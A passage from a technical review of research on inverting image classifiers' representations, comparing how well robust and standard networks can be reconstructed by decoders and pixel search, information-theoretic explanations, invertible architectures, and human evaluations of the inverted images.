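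Changing the decoder's random input while keeping the logits fixed shows how much of the image the logits leave undetermined. When Teterwak and colleagues did this, the reconstructions mostly varied in pose, size and position, and they varied more for the standard network than for the robust one. This suggests that the robust logits constrain the image more tightly, but the evidence depends on the decoder. A generator may fail to vary a property that the logits don't determine if its discriminator never learned to detect the missing variation.

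Teterwak and colleagues then altered the logits. Multiplying all of a robust network's logits by a constant changed almost nothing in the reconstruction except contrast and sharpness, so the content depends on the direction of the logit vector rather than its length. In the standard network, both affected content. Adding the same constant to every robust logit also changed mainly contrast and sharpness, with subtle effects on shape. This is odd because the softmax function cancels the added constant, so nothing in training should give it a meaning. Brightening the input images also shifted the robust logits systematically, which supports the finding.

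The decoder's reconstructions of misclassified photographs stayed faithful to the originals, which suggests that it does not merely draw a typical member of the predicted class. If it did, a dog misclassified as a cat would be reconstructed as a cat. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the misclassifications come from badly placed boundaries between classes, not from a flawed representation.

A further test complicates this conclusion. Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions of 500 images back through the classifier and checked whether its predictions matched those for the originals.

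| Network | Original classified correctly | Original misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| robust ResNet-152 | 54% | 35% |
| standard ResNet-152 | 49.3% | 29.9% |

Reconstructions of misclassified images look about as good as those of correctly classified images, but they preserve the classifier's prediction less often. Even in the best case, the prediction changes for nearly half of the reconstructions. With a thousand classes, this level of agreement still means that a good deal of information survives, but the decoder is far from an exact inverse of the classifier.

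The same paper offers evidence on whether a successful attack ruins the inversion of an image, which Lee and Chung's experiment left open. Teterwak and colleagues chose images on which a one-step attack had fooled both ResNet-152s. The robust network's reconstructions kept the visible shapes and were little worse than those of the unattacked originals. The standard network's reconstructions sometimes changed; for example, a fire engine changed colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. A successful attack on a robust network therefore need not spoil the reconstruction. This makes the attack a less likely explanation for Lee and Chung's failures, although they inverted a different network by pixel search, without a decoder to supply plausible shapes.

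### Reconstruction scores for convolutional layers

Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, measured the difference on three architectures. They inverted late convolutional layers rather than logits. These layers still have a grid of positions, so they can record where things are. In AlexNet, the layer has 6 by 6 positions with 256 values each, or 9,216 values in all. The decoder was a convolutional network that mirrors the classifier, and was the same for the robust and standard versions. They kept it simple so that they could attribute any improvement to the features rather than to a powerful decoder.

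With $R$ for the chosen layer, $G$ for the decoder and $D$ for a discriminator that estimates the probability that an image is real, the training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lambda_{\text{pix}}\|x-G(R(x))\|_1+\lambda_{\text{feat}}\|R(x)-R(G(R(x)))\|_2^2-\lambda_{\text{adv}}\log D(G(R(x)))\Big]$$

The pixel loss compares the reconstruction with the photograph. The feature loss compares the classifier's representations of the two images. The adversarial loss rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also trained some AlexNet decoders without the adversarial loss and others with the pixel loss alone.

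They scored the results with LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM. PSNR expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels, and a 3 dB increase means the error has halved. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and reaches 1 for identical images. Each cell below gives the average for the standard network, then for the robust one.

| Network and training images | Decoder losses | PSNR in dB (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
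|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | pixel | 17.56 / 19.90 | 0.454 / 0.505 | 0.624 / 0.596 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | pixel, feature | 14.46 / 17.18 | 0.103 / 0.284 | 0.713 / 0.601 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | pixel, feature, adversarial | 15.06 / 17.23 | 0.307 / 0.358 | 0.547 / 0.567 |
| VGG-16, 143 ImageNet classes | pixel, feature | 18.35 / 21.06 | 0.466 / 0.538 | 0.327 / 0.225 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | pixel, feature | 17.38 / 22.14 | 0.590 / 0.810 | 0.255 / 0.232 |

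The robust network scored higher on PSNR and SSIM in every row, with a PSNR advantage of 2.2 to 4.8 dB. PSNR varied between photographs by about 2 to 3 dB (one standard deviation), so an average gain of 2 dB is solid but not large. As in the 2019 experiments, the robust networks classified less accurately. VGG-16's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 65.0% to 48.7%, and WideResNet's from 93.8% to 89.4%.

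A standard network scores better in only one case, the LPIPS for AlexNet with all three losses, where it gets 0.547 and the adversarially trained network gets 0.567. Both decoders were trained with the same losses, so the explanation for DeePSiM's advantage does not apply. Adding the adversarial loss lowered LPIPS for both networks, but much more for the standard one, from 0.713 to 0.547. The discriminator pushes the decoder towards realistic texture, which may help most where the features alone produce the worst artefacts. If so, the standard network's LPIPS score in that row is partly due to the discriminator rather than the representation.

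### Decoders compared with pixel search

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues ran Engstrom and colleagues' pixel search on the same robust AlexNet layer, which supplies a score missing from the 2019 work.

| Method | Classifier | PSNR in dB | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixel search | robust AlexNet | 16.72 | 0.181 | 0.630 |
| decoder with all three losses | robust AlexNet | 17.23 | 0.358 | 0.567 |
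| decoder with all three losses | standard AlexNet | 15.06 | 0.307 | 0.547 |
| DeePSiM | standard CaffeNet | 15.32 | 0.417 | 0.531 |

The decoder improved on the search by only half a decibel, but it doubled SSIM. Apparently the search had found roughly the right colours in the right places, and the decoder mainly improved the local structure. Much of that improvement could come from training the decoder on photographs, where it learned what edges and textures usually look like.

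DeePSiM scored better than the robust decoder on SSIM and LPIPS, although it inverted a standard network. Its generator has 12.7 million parameters, compared with 4.7 million for the mirrored decoder. The choice of decoder can therefore matter as much as the choice of classifier. With the pixel loss alone, the standard AlexNet reached 17.56 dB, more than the robust AlexNet did with all three losses, so the training loss matters too. Scores from these experiments are comparable only when the decoder and losses are the same.

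### What the decoder adds

A decoder trained on photographs adds its own prior to the reconstructions, as the learned generator of Nguyen and colleagues does. Teterwak and colleagues saw this most clearly with Inception-V3, whose reconstructions were often more photorealistic than those of the standard ResNet-152 but less like the originals. For instance, a red T-shirt was reconstructed as a purple one with a different design. Because a realistic reconstruction can be inaccurate, it is useful to compare it with the original photograph.

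In both studies, the decoders for the robust and standard networks had the same design and were trained on the same photographs. A prior shared by both decoders cannot by itself produce a difference between their reconstructions, though it can hide or enlarge one. Testing on images unlike the training photographs reduces the prior's influence. Teterwak and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifiers and decoders on small photographs from CIFAR-100, handwritten digits from MNIST and clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and the robust network's reconstructions were substantially better. A prior learned from ImageNet is unlikely to supply the right digit, so the robust logits must have carried its shape. However, these results are selected pictures without scores, and the generalization has limits. When they rotated ordinary photographs by 90 degrees, the robust network's reconstructions deteriorated,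 and animals in particular were badly distorted.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues ran a similar test on image size and scored the results. They trained their AlexNet decoders on images of 224 by 224 pixels and then tested them on enlarged copies.

| Enlargement | PSNR, standard | PSNR, robust |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.06 dB | 17.23 dB |
| 2 times | 16.28 dB | 20.36 dB |
| 4 times | 15.43 dB | 22.58 dB |
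| 10 times | 13.10 dB | 23.96 dB |

A convolutional layer's output grows with its input, so an enlarged photograph has many more feature values for the same content, which should make reconstruction easier. Reconstruction did improve for the robust network. For the standard network, it improved at first and then fell below its starting level. On photographs with real detail at about 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, the scores were 14.3 and 18.4 dB. These results suggest that the standard network does worse partly because its features change in unfamiliar ways on unfamiliar input, so what the decoder learned no longer applies. Loss of image content cannot be the main reason for the decline, since the enlarged copies contain the same content.

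The feature loss poses a separate problem because minimizing it sends gradients back through the classifier into the decoder. The classifier's gradients therefore influence the result, though only during training. A standard network's gradients could misdirect the decoder as they do a pixel search. The AlexNet scores are consistent with this, since adding the feature loss to the pixel loss cut SSIM from 0.454 to 0.103 for the standard network and from 0.505 to 0.284 for the robust one.

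The loss weights may also have disadvantaged the standard network. In the inversion experiments with all three losses, both networks used the same loss weights, $\lambda_{\text{pix}} = 2\times10^{-6}$ and $\lambda_{\text{feat}} = 10^{-2}$. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained decoders for other tasks, they used a larger pixel weight for the standard network than for the robust one, 100 times larger for style transfer and 1,000 times larger for detecting unusual images. A similar adjustment might have improved the standard network's inversions.

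The pixel loss alone avoids both problems, because it has no weights to balance and sends no gradient through the classifier. With this loss, the robust AlexNet still scored 2.3 dB higher and did better on SSIM and LPIPS. This result and those of Teterwak and colleagues, whose decoder also never used the classifier's gradients, show that better gradients are not the only reason robust networks invert better. They do not settle whether robust networks hold more information, because a decoder may fail to recover information that is present.

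The WideResNet layer has 8 by 8 positions with 640 values each, or 40,960 values in total, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072. The layer is large enough to hold the entire image, yet the decoder for the standard network reached just 17.4 dB. The network may have discarded the missing detail, or it may have stored it in a form that a simple decoder cannot use.

### Perturbation radius and reconstruction quality

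Rojas-Gomez and colleagues tested whether representations become easier to invert as robustness increases, using five AlexNets, one standard and four adversarially trained with different $\ell_2$ radii.

In the paper by Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, the main text gives the radii as 0.5, 2, 3 and 4 divided by 255, but the appendix gives the radius of their usual AlexNet as 3, without the division. Both give seven attack steps of size 0.5. The appendix is almost certainly right, with pixel values from 0 to 1, because the radius, number of steps and step size then exactly match those of Engstrom and colleagues, whose software Rojas-Gomez and colleagues used. The AlexNet's loss of accuracy also supports the undivided radius. Spread over 150,528 values, an $\ell_2$ change of 3/255 is less than a hundredth of one brightness increment per value, and training against so small a change should barely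 reduce accuracy, yet the AlexNet trained at the radius labelled 3 lost 14 percentage points. The table below therefore uses the undivided radii.

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | PSNR in dB | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 53.7% | 13.12 | 0.20 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 14.41 | 0.26 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 15.50 | 0.30 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 39.8% | 15.53 | 0.26 | 0.629 |
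| 4 | 36.3% | 15.61 | 0.25 | 0.644 |

These decoders were trained on only part of ImageNet, so their scores are worse than the earlier ones for AlexNet. Every robust network beats the standard one on all three measures. SSIM and LPIPS are best at a radius of 2, and by 4 both are slightly worse than at 0.5. PSNR keeps rising, but by only 0.11 dB between 2 and 4. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues chose a radius of 3 for their other experiments as the best compromise. A radius of 2 looks better on their results, since PSNR is 0.03 dB lower than at 3 but SSIM and LPIPS are better and accuracy is four points higher.

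The peak may arise because training at a small radius mostly suppresses patterns invisible to people, while training at a larger radius also suppresses faint but visible edges and textures. Losing those would lower SSIM, which measures local structure, more than PSNR, which depends heavily on large areas of colour.

In a second series, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reconstructions were also best at a moderate radius. The standard network reached a PSNR of 14.7 dB, and a radius of 0.5 raised this to 18.5 dB. SSIM and LPIPS were best at a radius of 1, and PSNR was best at 1.5, with 19.6 dB. At larger radii, up to 3.5, PSNR stayed between 18.8 and 19.5 dB without a steady trend. It dropped by almost 0.8 dB between 2 and 2.5, then recovered most of that at 3. Such jumps suggest that chance differences between training runs are as large as the differences between neighbouring radii, so the exact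 position of the peak is uncertain, but the large improvement from the standard network to a radius of 0.5 is much more certain.

The best radius differs between datasets because a perturbation of the same $\ell_2$ length makes a larger change per value in a smaller image. If the perturbation is spread evenly, a radius of 1 changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 4.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, while a radius of 2 changes each value of a 224 by 224 image by about 1.3.

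## Whether an invertible representation holds more information

A classifier that tells dogs from cats does not need the colour of the sofa the animal lies on, and ignoring it should help the classifier recognise animals on other sofas. Teterwak and colleagues remark that a perfect classifier would keep only what bears on the class, and they were surprised at how well they could invert logits. Pixel searches and decoders recover more of the image from the representations of robust networks than from those of standard networks, even though robust networks classify unaltered photographs less accurately, which might suggest that they extract less from the image.

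Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) addressed this puzzle in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* and concluded that robust networks hold less information about the image. Teterwak and colleagues concluded that robust logits hold more. Both can be right because they define information differently. Terzi and colleagues mean what a classifier can use when noise disturbs its weights, while Teterwak and colleagues mean what a decoder can recover.

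### The information bottleneck

The idea that a classifier should discard what it does not need has a precise form, the information bottleneck. It relies on mutual information, written $I(Z;X)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$. For an image $X$ with label $Y$, the best representation $Z$ minimizes

$$-I(Z;Y)+\beta\,I(Z;X)$$

The first term rewards information about the label. The second penalizes all information about the image, whether or not it helps predict the label, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers still build on this objective. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) uses it to train robust networks, but says that a major drawback is the difficulty of computing the two terms.

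By this standard, a representation that reveals the sofa contains unnecessary information. If networks had to compress their input in this sense to generalize, an invertible network should generalize badly.

### Why Shannon information cannot rank networks

A trained network normally gives the same activations every time it processes the same image, which makes the second term useless for comparing networks. For example, a network might copy a number $X$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, to its output $Z$. If we divide the interval into 1,024 equal bins, the bin containing $Z$ identifies the bin containing $X$, which provides 10 bits of information. About a million bins would provide 20 bits. Mutual information is the upper limit over all such divisions, so here it is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses increasingly fine divisions to prove that mutual information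 is infinite for any continuous output that is a function of a continuous input.

A network can have infinite mutual information with its input even if it isn't invertible. Both networks in the two-pixel example do, although they reduce two values to one and so have no exact inverse. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that for several common activation functions, this mutual information is infinite for almost every choice of weights.

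Digital photographs are discrete, so an image of 150,528 values with 256 levels each can carry at most 1,204,224 bits. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) relies on this kind of finiteness to obtain meaningful bounds. But a deterministic network loses information about a digital image only if another image produces exactly the same activations. If that never happens, the mutual information between the photographs and the activations equals the entropy of the photographs, whatever the weights are. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes this mutual information as either infinite or constant for networks with strictly increasing activation functions.

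Rounding the activations gives a finite number that varies between networks but also depends on the rounding. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that such estimates often describe the geometry of the activations, as measured by the chosen estimator, rather than information. Amjad and Geiger raise the more basic objection that any reversible scrambling of a representation leaves both terms of the objective unchanged, even encryption that would make the activations useless to a linear classifier.

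### Sensitivity as a measure of information

Terzi and colleagues used Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the representation changes when the image changes slightly. A deterministic representation has no spread, so the definition requires some noise. If every activation has Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the Fisher information at an image is the matrix $J^\top J/\sigma^2$, where $J$ contains the derivative of each activation with respect to each pixel value. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in which the image can change, and its eigenvalue is the squared sensitivity of the representation in that direction, divided by $\sigma^2$.

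For a small perturbation $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$, Terzi and colleagues derive

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. Since the attack looks for the direction in which the network reacts most, they treat adversarial training as a penalty on $\lambda_1$. Random noise of the same length would penalize only the average eigenvalue. If the network were sensitive in just one of 150,528 directions, the random penalty would be 150,528 times weaker.

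Their simplest example is a classifier with two classes, $p(y=1|x)=1/(1+e^{-w^\top x})$, for which

$$F=c\,ww^\top,\qquad \operatorname{tr}F=c\,\|w\|_2^2,\qquad c=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(1|x)\,p(-1|x)\big]$$

In the two-pixel networks, the squared norm of the weights is 2,501 for $(1,50)$ and 1.0004 for $(1,0.02)$. If the faint pattern $q$ never exceeds 0.01 in real photographs, $c$ is similar for both, and the trace is about 2,500 times larger for $(1,50)$, the standard kind of network. At the boundary between the classes, a worst-case change of length 0.01 moves the standard network's probability from 50% to 62%, and the other network's only to 50.25%.

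The entry of $F$ for the visible content $p$ is $c$ in both kinds of network. The entry for the faint pattern $q$ is $0.0004c$ in the robust kind and $2{,}500c$ in the other. Nearly all the Fisher information that the robust kind lacks is therefore about the faint pattern.

Deep networks only partly follow this example. Adversarial training limits changes in the class probabilities, but not necessarily in the representation. Terzi and colleagues prove that a linear last layer can only lower the trace of the Fisher information, so the representation can stay sensitive in directions that the last layer ignores. They also found that adversarial training reduced the norm of a deep network's weights only when $\varepsilon$ was greater than 1, and suspect there are two regimes.

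### Effective information

To measure what a deterministic classifier really uses, Terzi and colleagues borrowed a concept from Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*. The idea is to disturb the weights as much as the task allows and see what the representation still reveals. With $L$ for the training loss, the disturbed weights follow the distribution $Q$ that minimizes

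$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[L(\theta)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

Here $P$ is a broad reference distribution, chosen before anyone has seen the data, and $\beta$ sets the noise level. The second term favours noise, and the first resists it wherever it would raise the loss. When both distributions are Gaussian, weights that hardly affect the output receive a lot of noise $n$, and important weights receive little. Effective information is the mutual information that remains:

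$$I_{\mathrm{eff},\beta}(x;z)=I(x;z_n),\qquad z_n=R_{\theta+n}(x)$$

Terzi and colleagues then use an approximation that brings back the Fisher information:

$$I_{\mathrm{eff},\beta}(x;z)\approx H(x)-\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac12\log\frac{(2\pi e)^d}{|F_{z|x}|}\right]$$

$H(x)$ is the entropy of the images, $d$ is the number of pixel values, and $|F_{z|x}|$ is the determinant of the Fisher information. The expectation is the uncertainty about the image that remains after seeing the noisy representation. Lower sensitivity leaves more uncertainty, so Terzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training compresses the image much as the information bottleneck requires.

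That step is open to doubt because a determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, whereas adversarial training reduces the largest. If two eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 become 10, the largest falls tenfold but the product rises from 1 to 100, and the formula gives more effective information. The approximation also assumes that the images compatible with a representation cluster around a single image. A ResNet-18 computes 512 activations from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so changing the image in at least 2,560 directions has no first-order effect on the activations. The determinant is then zero and the formula breaks down.

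The experimental support is indirect. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the weights could tolerate more noise as the perturbation radius grew. Terzi and colleagues use a formula that links this tolerance to the effective information in the activations, and infer that the activations carry less of it. They treat the noise as an approximation of the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. But Achille and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because whoever measures the information is free to choose the noise distribution.

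### Effective images

Terzi and colleagues also tried to picture what the classifier uses. An effective image solves the inversion problem with noise in the weights that produce the target representation:

$$x_{\mathrm{eff}}=\arg\min_{x'}\big\|R_{\theta+n}(x)-R_\theta(x')\big\|_2$$

Their algorithm differs slightly from this definition. It keeps the target representation clean and, at every step, draws new noise for the network used to compute the gradient. Either way, the result should lose details that depend on finely tuned weights and keep the features the classifier can rely on. A robust feature can still be a poor one. In CIFAR-10, for example, the colour green is closely associated with the class "frog".

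When the noise was drawn only once, before the search started, the search converged after about 200 steps, compared with about 8,000 on the undisturbed network, and the reconstructions looked much better. Terzi and colleagues suggest that a network is less smooth far from its training images and that noise helps the search escape from poor local solutions. But fixed noise cannot repeatedly push the search out of such solutions. It only changes the network slightly, and why the changed network should be easier to search remains unclear. Still, the finding shows that some flaws in plain inversions of robust networks come from the search rather than from content missing from the representation.

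Terzi and colleagues inverted ResNet-18s trained with different radii $\varepsilon$ and found that a moderate radius worked best. Smaller radii left the network too irregular to invert, and larger ones removed detail. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues later found a similar peak when they inverted with decoders, so the search is probably not the only cause of the lost detail.

### Recoverable information and usable information

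The two-pixel networks show how a representation can hold less information in total and still give a better picture. Suppose that $p$ and $q$ are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs $R$. This noise acts on the representation rather than the weights, but it serves the same purpose. The mutual information can then be calculated exactly.

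| Information in the noisy representation | $R=p+50q$ | $R=p+0.02q$ |
|---|---|---|
| about the whole image $(p,q)$ | 3.49 bits | 3.33 bits |
| about the visible content $p$ | 1.14 bits | 3.33 bits |

The first network holds slightly more information about the image, but much of it is about a mixture of $p$ and $q$ that nobody can separate. A person who compares a reconstruction with the original notices only $p$, so they prefer the second network. In this example, it is true both that adversarial training reduces information and that robust representations reveal more of the image.

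An experiment by Teterwak and colleagues comes close to testing this on real networks. They added the same amount of Gaussian noise to the logits of the robust and the standard ResNet-152 and decoded the result. The noise altered both sets of reconstructions, but those from the robust network still resembled one another enough for a viewer to group them by original image. The content changed far more in the standard network's reconstructions. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the standard logits lying closer together, but the distances they report from images to their class averages are 42.33 for the standard network and 43.78 for the robust one, and a 3% difference hardly seems large enough to explain the result. The robust logits apparently store visible content in a form that noise damages less, and a single total for effective information would not show this.

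The clean decoder experiments measure something different, because a decoder that reads undisturbed activations can use differences too small for the classifier to rely on under noise. Terzi and colleagues accordingly argue that a network doesn't have to destroy irrelevant details, only make them inaccessible to its classifier. They expected such details to be useful for other tasks, and they report that robust representations transferred better to visually distant datasets but worse to similar ones.

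How much of the input a decoder recovers also depends on the decoder. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each layer, they measured the share of variance in small patches of the layer's input that a decoder could reconstruct from its output. Wider decoders kept recovering more wherever a layer really compressed its input, so the score is a lower bound. Comparisons between trained and random layers depended less on the decoder than the scores did. In 18 of 20 cases, the simplest and widest decoders led to the same conclusion about whether a trained layer preserved more than a random one. This gives some reassurance about comparing robust and standard networks through identical decoders, although Spiridonov and colleagues tested no robust networks.

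### Networks that are invertible by construction

Invertibility on its own is easy to obtain. A network that copies its input is perfectly invertible and has learned nothing. A useful classifier can be invertible as well, as Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, showed with an architecture that allows an exact inverse. Each block of an i-RevNet splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$, and outputs

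$$\big(b,\;a+\mathcal{F}(b)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is a small convolutional network. Since the output contains $b$, one can compute $\mathcal{F}(b)$ again and subtract it to recover $a$, even if $\mathcal{F}$ itself has no inverse. Rearranging pixels into extra channels replaces the usual pooling. Only the final step, which averages over positions and computes the class scores, loses information.

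One version had an error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as a 50-layer ResNet, though it used 181 million weights to the ResNet's 26 million. A version with 29 million weights had an error rate of 26.7%, and its inverse reproduced ImageNet photographs with a relative error of about three parts in a million. A network can therefore generalize without discarding information before its last step, which explains part of the puzzle about robust networks without appealing to robustness.

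Yet the i-RevNet's inverse is very different from the inversions that gradient descent produces from a robust network. In a typical case, 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 directions in the image accounted for 80% of the network's squared sensitivity, and 10,000 for 97%. Changes along the other directions barely affect the representation. The exact formula can still recover them, but a gradient search would have difficulty doing so, which is why Jacobsen and colleagues built the inverse into the architecture. When they interpolated between two representations, the images in between were noisy, though mostly still recognizable.

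### Excessive invariance

A later experiment shows more directly that a representation can contain the whole image even when the classifier's output does not reflect what the image depicts. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network whose final output has as many values as the image. The first 1,000 values, $z_s$, are the logits, and the classifier does not use the rest, $z_n$. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, slightly lower than a ResNet-18's 30.4%.

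They then took the logits from one photograph and the ignored values from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network assigned it exactly the class probabilities of the first. Nearly any content could be combined with any set of logits. A gradient search achieved the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152, so the invertible architecture was not the cause.

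This seems to contradict the recognizable pictures that Teterwak and colleagues decoded from the logits of a standard ResNet-152, but the two results concern different images. In ordinary photographs, logits and visible content vary together, and a decoder trained on photographs learns that connection. The connection doesn't hold for the constructed images. A good reconstruction therefore shows that logits reveal the content of typical photographs, but not whether the logits would change if that content changed.

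Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss. Because their network is invertible, all the information that the image carries about its label survives, divided into two parts:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n|z_s)$$

Ordinary training increases only $I(y;z_s)$. Once a few features predict the label well, using the others does little to lower the loss. The remedy was to train a second classifier to read the label from $z_n$ and train the network to prevent it. This was tested on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the class, and the pixel was removed from the test images. The error rate fell from 57.1% with ordinary training to 34.7%. When background textures revealed the class instead, it fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. The network still failed often, but it relied less on the shortcut. It was invertible under both kinds of training, so invertibility did not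 determine which features the classifier used.

Adversarial training addresses excessive sensitivity to changes that people overlook, but it can worsen the opposite fault, excessive invariance. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) report that classifiers trained to resist perturbations of bounded size were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. Some of these changes were within the bound. The training objective rewards the same prediction everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of a training image, even where a person would see something else. Inversions of ordinary photographs can easily miss this invariance, because it shows only when someone compares two images that differ in the feature the network ignores.

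## Whether people and other networks recognize the inverted images

The network used to produce an inverted image provides little evidence of whether the image is recognizable, because the search makes its representation match the target whatever the image looks like. Standard CLIP's noisy reconstructions, for example, scored at least 0.99 under the encoder used to produce them. People and other networks play no part in the search, so they can provide independent evidence. For the pixel searches described so far, researchers mostly relied on their own inspection of the images, while Teterwak and colleagues' comparison of decoded images relied on four people.

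### Asking people

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, inverted 100 photographs through each of several networks and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the results. They started each inversion from random noise and minimized the mismatch between its representation and the target image's. They added a regularizer in some experiments but not for the surveys. Three workers completed each survey, which included attention checks.

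In the two-choice test, a worker saw an inverted image and chose whether the target or the noise the search started from looked more like it. In the matching test, a worker saw three targets and matched each inverted image to one of them, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The table shows the percentage of times workers chose the correct target. The robust networks were adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

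| Dataset and architecture | Two-choice, standard | Two-choice, robust | Matching, standard | Matching, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.2% | 96.0% | 38.6% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 9.8% | 98.7% | 42.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-V3 | 0.2% | 82.0% | 38.4% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.2% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 55.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 93.2% | 33.3% | 96.0% |
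| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 99.5% | 38.4% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.0% | 95.5% | 34.0% | 91.8% |

For standard networks, the workers nearly always said the result looked like the noise. The two-choice test is easy to pass, since an inversion only has to look more like a photograph than like random pixels. The matching test requires enough detail to tell one photograph from another. For ImageNet, Nanda and colleagues also made a harder version of the matching test, using photographs that people in an earlier study had rated as similar. Workers still correctly matched 97.1% of the inversions from the robust ResNet-50, 90.7% from VGG-16 and 87.8% from ResNet-18. These figures partly supply the failure rate missing from the 2019 experiments, which used the same norm and radius.

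VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is an exception. Its accuracy was 79.8% on unaltered images and 48.4% under attack, close to the robust ResNet-18's 80.8% and 50.9%, but workers preferred the target to the noise in only 39% of cases. Resistance to small perturbations therefore does not guarantee that people will recognize an inversion. The same architecture did well on ImageNet, so neither the architecture nor the training method alone explains the failure.

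Another survey used random noise as the targets. Workers judged whether each inversion looked more like the target noise or the noise at the start of the search. For two kinds of target noise, they chose the target in 70.7% and 93.6% of cases for the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, but in only 28.7% and 65.1% for the robust ResNet-18. Engstrom and colleagues had inverted structured random patterns successfully, but these results suggest that success depends on the network and the pattern. People find it harder to compare two noise images, so the lower scores reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the inversions.

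### Replacing people with LPIPS

To examine more networks than they could afford to have workers judge, Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS instead, averaging the results from four feature networks. They consider it reliable because it ranks the inverted networks much as people do. It separates robust from standard networks but often underestimates how recognizable an inversion is. By LPIPS, only 53% to 59% of the robust ImageNet networks' inversions were closer to the target than to the noise, compared with 93% to 99.5% according to the workers. Among those networks, VGG-16 ranked first by LPIPS, whereas people ranked ResNet-50 first. The LPIPS results also varied by about 20 percentage points with the choice of feature network, so small differences between robust networks mean little on this measure.

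Larger differences in score suggest that other parts of training matter too. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 scored 76.5% with the usual random flips, colour changes and rotations of the training images, but 30.0% without them. Removing them made no difference for DenseNet-121, and standard networks scored at or near zero even with stronger alterations. Adversarial training without labels also worked. In the early and middle stages of training, a ResNet-18 that learned to give similar representations to altered copies of a photograph scored higher than the best network trained with labels.

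Robust networks did much worse in one set of ImageNet results. To save computation, Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with free adversarial training, using perturbations of up to 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. By LPIPS, 13% of the ResNet-18's inversions were closer to the target than to the noise, and none of the ResNet-50's were. The norm is unlikely to be the only reason, because Croce and colleagues obtained recognizable images from CLIP encoders trained with the same bound. Still, the result suggests that adversarially trained networks are not all equally invertible.

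### How the regularizer changes the verdict

Nanda and colleagues asked why earlier studies disagreed about whether the late layers of standard networks respond to images as people do. They suspected that the regularizers caused the disagreement, so they repeated their inversions with two kinds of regularizer.

The first was meant to make the images look natural. They tried smoothness penalties, a search over Fourier coefficients and random transformations, and kept the transformations, which gave the best-looking results. The other regularizer was adversarial:

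$$P(x)=-\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x_2)$$

One term of the objective rewards an image for looking unlike its target, while the rest rewards it for having a similar representation. The table gives the percentage of inversions that were closer to the target than to the noise, as measured by LPIPS.

| Network | No regularizer | Random transformations | Adversarial regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, robust | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
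| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard | 0.0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-V3, robust | 23.3% | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-V3, standard | 0.0% | 21.9% | 0.3% |
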